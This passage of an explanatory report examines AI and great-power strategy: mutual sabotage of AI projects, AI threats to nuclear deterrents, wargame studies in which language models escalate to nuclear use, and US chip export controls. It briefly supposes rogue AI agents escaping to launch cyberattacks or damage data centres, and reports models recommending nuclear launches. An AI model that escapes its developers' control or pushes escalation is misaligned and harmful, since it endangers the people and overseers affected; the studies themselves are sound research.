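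Espionage could make matters worse, because the access a state needs to monitor a project may also let it steal the results. A government that caught a foreign spy in its best laboratory would not know whether the spy had come to monitor the work or to steal it. The government would also want to hide its progress, and might spread false information to appear further behind than it was.

These problems could cause a state to miss a real project or attack a harmless one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is starting an intelligence explosion, and that American intelligence would detect a real one 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. The probability that an alarm is correct is then 4/13.5, or about 30%.

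Suppose ignoring a real project would do the United States 100 units of harm, while an attack would do it 20 and would certainly stop the project. Waiting after an alarm has an expected harm of about 30, so a rational government attacks, even though its rival is probably innocent. If better monitoring cut the rate of false alarms to 2%, an alarm would be correct about 68% of the time. The government would still attack after an alarm, but there would be far fewer false alarms.

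Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and so strikes first, but this fear seems somewhat overstated. In a nuclear crisis, the side that strikes first may hope to destroy the weapons aimed at it, whereas destroying a data centre would leave the rival's missiles and cyber forces intact. The pressure to strike first would be greater if one side's AI were itself about to become a means of defence or attack.

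Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. This is a persuasive reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to show that MAIM would remove it. A government that has publicly promised to act against superintelligence projects may feel more pressure to act on a doubtful report. Much of the case for stability therefore depends on the transparency measures, which could help even without an explicit threat.

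### Would sabotage be enough to deter?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable regime requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's programme and enough ability to sabotage it. Even then, the threat might not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or carries on and is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Abecassis thinks that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to stop it from trying.

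This objection holds if stopping leaves a state with nothing. But a state might give up only the attempt at superintelligence and keep ordinary AI services, which would have considerable value. Suppose successfully building superintelligence is worth 10, keeping ordinary AI is worth 4, and sabotage destroys both, leaving 0.

| Chance of sabotage if the state races | Chance of sabotage if it holds back | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Better choice |
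|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5 | 4 | Race |
| 70% | 0% | 3 | 4 | Hold back |
| 70% | 30% | 3 | 2.8 | Race |

In the first two rows, the threat deters only if the chance of sabotage is above 60%. If holding back were worth nothing, sabotage would have to be certain. Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to aim threats at especially risky methods therefore makes sense, since it gives the rival something worth keeping and a safer way to pursue it.

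They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a rival that refused to stop. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Its refusal to negotiate or open its projects would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger measures. But learning those intentions could bring these states closer to war. In Powell's example from the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Germany wanted.

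### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have enough foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival's AI project. Abecassis shares this doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI companies and that military cyber units prepare attacks on a rival's technology as part of their job. They add that many American security analysts understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts probably do too. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, has publicly urged American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres.

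This makes the lower steps of the ladder fairly believable. But preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one. American officials planned attacks on China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, then decided against them. The higher a threat is on the ladder, the less we can infer about a president's decision from an agency's enthusiasm for it.

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether there would be a decisive lead to prevent, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds of an attack are high if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets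 AGI first.

In the study's earlier version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

That finding fits poorly with MAIM, which mostly predicts that the trailing state will attack the leader. The finding is plausible, though, because a state that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do, while a state without it would have to risk war over a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the government most willing to use sabotage might use it to win the race rather than to prevent anyone from winning.

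China might not want to attack an American project. Mueller suggests it might prefer to follow closely behind, let the United States solve the hard problems, and then put the technology to better use. In that case, Chinese leaders would want to steal from the leading American laboratories and would gain nothing by disabling them. They might also doubt that the American government could control AGI developed by a private company.

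Mueller's advice about what leaders should believe is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. MAIM can deter only if governments see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. Mueller advises the country ahead in the race not to oversell AGI's military potential, because a frightened rival is more likely to attack. He admits that companies trying to attract investors have more influence over these beliefs than the American government does.

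### Who sabotaged the project?

A state cannot easily deter covert sabotage by threatening retaliation, because it may never learn who was responsible. Mueller considers this one of the hardest problems in protecting AI projects, but adds that attacks small enough to deny may do only limited damage. Wildeford and Delaney give the difficulty of attribution as one reason MAIM would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence.

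Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur might be. This is true of the decision to start a project, but they also describe early escalations as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to recognise the damage as sabotage, identify who caused it and understand the intended message. It will carry on if it takes the damage for an accident, and it may retaliate against an uninvolved country if it misidentifies the saboteur.

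AI systems that act without orders would also make it harder to tell whether a government had ordered an attack. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. If an agent built in one country escaped and damaged a data centre in another, the victim might reasonably but wrongly suspect the first country's government. The victim might also believe a government that had ordered an attack but claimed an agent had escaped. MAIM would make both mistakes more dangerous, because each side would already expect the other to attack its data centres.

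### What a state gains by holding back

In the third row of the sabotage table, the state still faces a 70% chance of attack if it races, but it also faces a 30% chance of attack if it holds back and runs only ordinary AI services. It then does slightly better by racing, because holding back no longer offers enough protection. Poor monitoring could produce this result without any bad faith, since a rival that raises many false alarms will attack many harmless projects.

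Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem, and want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve consumers. Arnold is not optimistic that either the United States or China would make this distinction accurately and in time. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early work on verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. They hope deterrence will give states a reason to adopt these tools, because a government that wants to avoid sabotage has to prove that its project is harmless.

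A state that can disable a superintelligence project could probably also disrupt an ordinary AI company that was taking its markets. The target would therefore need some reason to believe that its rival would not sabotage it if it complied. Mueller notes that promises of restraint work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well, and when neither has much to gain by breaking the deal. A threat of sabotage does not itself provide such benefits, so it would probably have to come with trade, shared technology or some other incentive.

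### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller considers the same conflict from the side of a state that fears an attack on its AI programme. The first option he discusses is to protect the programme by hiding, defending or hardening it, or by spreading it over enough sites to survive damage. The state has to pay for this protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as protection, but these could start a major war.

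A second option is to threaten punishment. Large nuclear and conventional forces probably deter large strikes, but they are less useful against small or ambiguous ones. An exchange of attacks on AI projects might even suit the state that is behind, because, as Mueller suggests, it might gladly lose its own project if its opponent lost a more valuable one.

The state could instead reassure its rival, to make restraint look better than attacking. Mueller notes that Japan chose a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders saw no tolerable alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they faced decisive defeat in the AI race. Reassurance might include joint development, technology exchanges or more openness about the programme's aims. He also mentions MAIM's more drastic idea of leaving one's own AI infrastructure open to attack. This would work only if the rival believed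 it could do enough damage, but the American AI sector is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned.

A government can combine these approaches, but it cannot make its AI programme both as secure and as vulnerable as possible. RAND researchers have since leaned towards security. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

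An AI industry that can absorb some sabotage and recover gives an attacker less to gain. It also gives its own government less reason to panic over a doubtful warning. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. Whether vulnerable or resilient projects are more dangerous depends on whether a state can recover from coming second. A state that could recover would have little reason to attack a resilient rival, but one that could not would most fear a rival whose project only missiles could stop.

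MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, which may not be possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for much tighter security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Many of the precautions that protect a model from theft also protect a project from disruption. A company that locked out terrorists would probably also lock out some foreign saboteurs, leaving a frightened rival state with fewer options short of an open attack.

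## AI and the survival of nuclear forces

A government that feared a rival's AI project could still leave the project alone if it were confident that its own nuclear forces would survive whatever the project produced. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this confidence may not last. AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that missile submarines could no longer hide. It might also track mobile launchers on land, or make missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. James Fearon, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a well-prepared nuclear power could counter all of these threats.

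### Counterforce before AI

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers had been making such attacks easier for decades. States protect their nuclear weapons mainly by burying them in hardened silos or by hiding them. Accurate guidance makes silos easier to destroy, and better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find. Lieber and Press estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017.

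In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could probably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. At the time, Russia kept few submarines at sea and its early-warning system had gaps. It has since brought new submarines and mobile missiles into service. A neglected deterrent can therefore decay, but its owner can also repair it. Lieber and Press's argument is most worrying for states with small arsenals, which have fewer weapons and less money to spend on hiding them.

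### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks most radio waves, including radar, and light fades within a few hundred metres, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. AI could pick out faint engine sounds from the ocean's background noise and combine them with other clues, such as small magnetic disturbances. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones to follow up each possible detection.

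The main obstacle to finding submarines is the size of the ocean. Ten days after leaving port at 10 km/h, a submarine could be anywhere within 2,400 km, an area of about 18 million square kilometres if no land is in the way. If each listening device can detect the submarine from 10 km away, the searcher needs at least 57,600 devices. If AI doubled each device's range, the searcher would need at least 14,400. AI can extend the range only so far, because no algorithm can recover a sound that was too faint for the device to record.

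A country searching for submarines may not need to cover a whole ocean, because it can wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves, or watch the few straits that Chinese submarines use to reach the open Pacific. During the Cold War the United States tracked noisy Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them in defended waters near home. Navies can also use decoys that sound like submarines. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not reach them.

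The attacker also has to destroy every submarine at almost the same moment. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten is about 35%. A single surviving American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on large trucks. AI can search satellite images for these trucks far faster than human analysts can, including radar images taken at night or through cloud. It might also learn where crews tend to hide.

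Finding a mobile launcher is only useful if it is still there when the warhead arrives. A launcher truck driving at 40 km/h can be up to 20 km away after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile. If a nuclear warhead destroys trucks within 5 km, the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to cover the circle in which the truck might be. If a nearby submarine fires the warheads and they arrive in 15 minutes, the attacker needs at least four. Roads and terrain reduce these numbers by limiting where a heavy truck can drive. If the attacker could watch the truck continuously and redirect the warhead in flight, one warhead might be enough.

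Past attempts to find and destroy mobile missiles went badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile forces, but in its later survey the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Today's sensors are much better, but China and Russia are far larger than Iraq and could shoot at the aircraft and satellites looking for their missiles.

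Fearon points out that no AI could predict a general's line of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin. A launcher crew could choose its route the same way. Random routes would protect the crew from prediction but not from continuous observation, so the crew would also need tunnels, decoys or ways of blinding the sensors. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining data from enough sensors to find every target may be too hard for any computer. A defender can make the task harder by adding decoys. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI-generated deception, a "fog of war machine", among the dangers to stability, but it would also help a state hide its launchers.

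### Missile defence

No treaty has limited missile defences since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but physical constraints still limit them. Current American defences against long-range missiles try to hit warheads in space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI could help a defence tell them apart by comparing small differences in their heat and motion.

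If a defence fires two interceptors at each of 1,000 incoming warheads, and each interceptor has an independent 90% chance of success, ten warheads get through on average. If every warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from warheads, it needs 20,000 interceptors instead of 2,000 to do equally well. An AI system that recognised every decoy would bring the requirement back down to 2,000, but an average of ten warheads would still get through.

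Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a disarming strike, because an attacker can design its weapons to avoid whatever the defender builds. Hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight and weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit can arrive on paths that are hard to predict. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defences. In an extreme case, a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 and used them to attack bomber bases.

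These alternatives would probably preserve deterrence, but some would make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would be harder to guard than one in a silo, and its discovery could start a war.

### Attacking the chain of command

Nuclear forces also depend on a command system that detects an attack, informs leaders and carries their orders to the crews. An AI system very good at finding software flaws might block those orders, forge them or feed false information into the warning network.

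This route differs from the others because one success could disable many weapons at once. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one separately. On average five survive, and the attacker is very unlikely to destroy them all. If all 100 instead depend on a single communications link that the attacker has a 95% chance of cutting, the average number of usable warheads is still five, but there is a 95% chance that the country cannot retaliate at all.

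One countermeasure is to avoid depending on a single communications link. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Fearon suggests separating nuclear computers more strictly from other networks and using printed tables of random codes to confirm orders. He also expects any communications failure to be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

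Isolating a network from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached machines on an isolated network, probably on a USB drive. Fearon accepts that sabotage of the weapons themselves might take a long time to repair. But an attacker would have trouble knowing whether its hidden code still worked, and the defender could use AI to find the same flaws first. Each side might also suspect that the other had penetrated its systems, which Fearon thinks could make both slightly more reluctant to start a complicated operation.

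### A strike nobody can rehearse

The table shows how reliable a disarming strike on 100 warheads would have to be if the attacker's chance of destroying each one did not depend on what happened to the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

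A missile defence could stop some of the warheads that survive a strike on the arsenal. If the strike has a 95% chance of destroying each warhead and the defence stops 90% of those that survive, each original warhead has only a 0.5% chance of reaching its target. With 100 warheads, the defence raises the chance that none reaches its target from 0.6% to about 61%. With 1,000 warheads, that chance is only 0.7%. Modest progress in several methods of countering nuclear weapons at once could therefore threaten a small arsenal long before it threatened a large one.

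Fearon mainly argues that a leader could not know which row of the table applied. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day, but nobody can hold a trial war against a rival's real submarines, launchers and command posts. Thousands of steps in an attack would have to go right the first time. AI could run better simulations, but these would depend on assumptions that nobody could check.

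Even a small doubt about an AI system's estimate matters to a president considering a first strike. Suppose the system estimates that a strike has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, but the president thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 95%. The chance of escaping retaliation is then about 72%, which leaves more than a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

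This is a good reason to think a leader would not attack in calm times to gain an advantage. It is less convincing for a leader who already expects to be attacked, because waiting then looks dangerous too. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He objects that if one may imagine an AI with any ability that physics allows, no policy would help, and the only rational response would be to destroy all such research everywhere.

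Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "subnuclear dominance", a lesser kind of superiority that would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A state that had it might wreck its rival's infrastructure with cyberattacks or defeat its army with new drones. Fearon answers that nuclear weapons turned conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea is far poorer than the United States, but it can accept a very high risk to preserve its government. An AI lead could matter more in a dispute over something the weaker side would not risk its cities for, and Fearon accepts that AI might help a state seize marginal territory.

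### When governments fear for their deterrent

A government may act on even an unjustified fear for its nuclear forces, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this could make it quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely, but he too worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

The least dramatic reaction to a growing threat to nuclear forces is to build more weapons. If a government wants ten warheads to survive an attack on average, it needs 100 when the attacker can destroy 90% of them, 200 at 95% and 1,000 at 99%. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads by 2024. Analysts often cite fear of precise American weapons and missile defences as one reason for the arsenal's growth. A larger arsenal may restore Beijing's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive, but it also makes Washington more worried.

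A second reaction is to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. This makes a vulnerable force less likely to be destroyed in an attack but more likely to be launched by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If a country that launches on warning faces a 1% chance each year of a false alarm convincing enough to act on, the chance of at least one such alarm over 50 years is about 39%. A government confident that its submarines would survive an attack can wait to confirm that one has occurred before it retaliates.

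A third is to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", to ensure that it could strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, the system was not fully automatic. The leaders had to activate it during a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it did little to deter the United States, but it may have reassured Soviet leaders that they did not have to act on the first warning.

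Automation could be tempting for the same reason today. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. Automation could also help a state in bargaining. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system stands behind it, because leaders have less power to back down. This would solve a commitment problem, but leaders would lose the chance to correct an error.

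### Language models in nuclear crises

Even if people make the final decision, AI may influence the reports and options they see. Researchers have therefore asked language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to act as leaders or advisers in imaginary crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and were told that these would have real consequences. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their instructions probably affected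 the results. The models are also now several generations old.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

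At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

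Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, but the rules of the game favoured escalation, because whichever side escalated further gained territory and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, which a rule simulating accidents raised to all-out war. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

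A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising. They put the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times each, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening it in 8% to 22%.

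The answers were also unstable. All five runs of a crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Models recommended these options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the countries have different strategies and a good adviser might treat them differently.

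The format of a test can give a misleading picture of whether models would cooperate on arms control. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused to cooperate in about 70% of their answers to the arms control questions. But in a smaller test that let models reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to the only country with usable nuclear weapons, a situation that a successful disarming strike would create. The models advised on the last move of a game, when a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and their instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Even when the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and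 several other models recommended one almost every time in every language.

The language Claude reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. Given an English question, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs and human lives more often. Touchent suggests this reflects how Japanese texts describe nuclear weapons, but could not inspect the training data. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so even a small change in wording had a large effect.

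GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the design.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a crisis over many turns against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

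The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. Still, the table makes it hard to tell whether GPT-5.2 is cautious or aggressive. A defence ministry that tested an AI adviser in one kind of exercise could badly misjudge the advice it would give in another. The ministry would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with the same instructions and information, and ask each question many times.

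The experiments are much weaker evidence of how states would behave. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would have recommended fewer nuclear threats. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. He also notes that people have had nuclear weapons for only 80 years, so human restraint may be weaker than it looks.

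Leaders do not always follow aggressive advice. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended bombing Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a blockade instead. None of these experiments tested whether a president would reject aggressive advice from an AI as readily as Kennedy rejected it from the Joint Chiefs.

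## Chip export controls and Taiwan, 2022-2026

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit which chips Chinese companies can put in their data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that developers use to train advanced AI, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over these chips even outside the United States, because companies need American technology to design and make them.

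### From banned chips to rented ones

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips to China, so it designed the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover the H800 as well.

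BIS now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Ban from October 2022 |
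| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then a licence requirement, eased in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Ban, then case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Ban |

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control chip sales worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have capped sales to most countries while leaving close allies largely free to buy. It also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

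The administration also kept changing its policy on China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in August agreed with Nvidia that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited China to half as many of a given chip as American customers had received. An American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders. The rule covered only chips already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia could not design a new one to fit the limits.

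The stated aim had also become far more modest. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The January 2026 rule was meant only to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that exporters still needed licences to ship chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This had become unclear when the government dropped the diffusion rule, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

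On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Its stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI on American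 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s at full power. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s in 2024 to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A Chinese company can therefore rent a little more than a third as many chips before the provider needs a licence. It could rent more by using several unconnected sites, but those would be better for running models than for training a large one.

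Enforcement may be difficult. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority to regulate it. BIS (2026) also announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia days earlier, in a controversy involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possible breaches of the controls.

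### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two AI models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

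Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order kept little from China. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added a new filter, and general access to Fable returned the next day.

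A government can cut off access to a model in an afternoon and restore it just as fast, which it cannot do with chips that have already left the country. But this order also cut off allies and some of Anthropic's own staff. Governments in Europe and Asia may conclude that they cannot count on American AI. The November rule, which repealed the standing control on model weights, gave no indication of when Washington might cut off access again.

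### Rare earths and the truce

China's best means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory robots, and in small amounts in chipmaking. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Car makers in several countries had to stop production lines within weeks.

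In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Nine days after the rule was published, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. This came close to copying the American claim of authority over chips made in Taiwan. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff.

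Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had imposed in April. In exchange, the United States suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The truce between the United States and China looks like a form of deterrence. Each country could halt production at some of the other's factories, and both stepped back after a few weeks. But each is also trying to depend less on the other. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and China has put tens of billions of dollars of public money into its chip industry. Whichever country becomes self-sufficient first will have less to fear from another round of restrictions.

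### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his government's policy, but evidence from manufacturing mostly supports his claim. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Chinese companies cannot buy them. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has used older machines to roughly match TSMC's 2018 standard, at higher cost and with more waste. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the advanced machine. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

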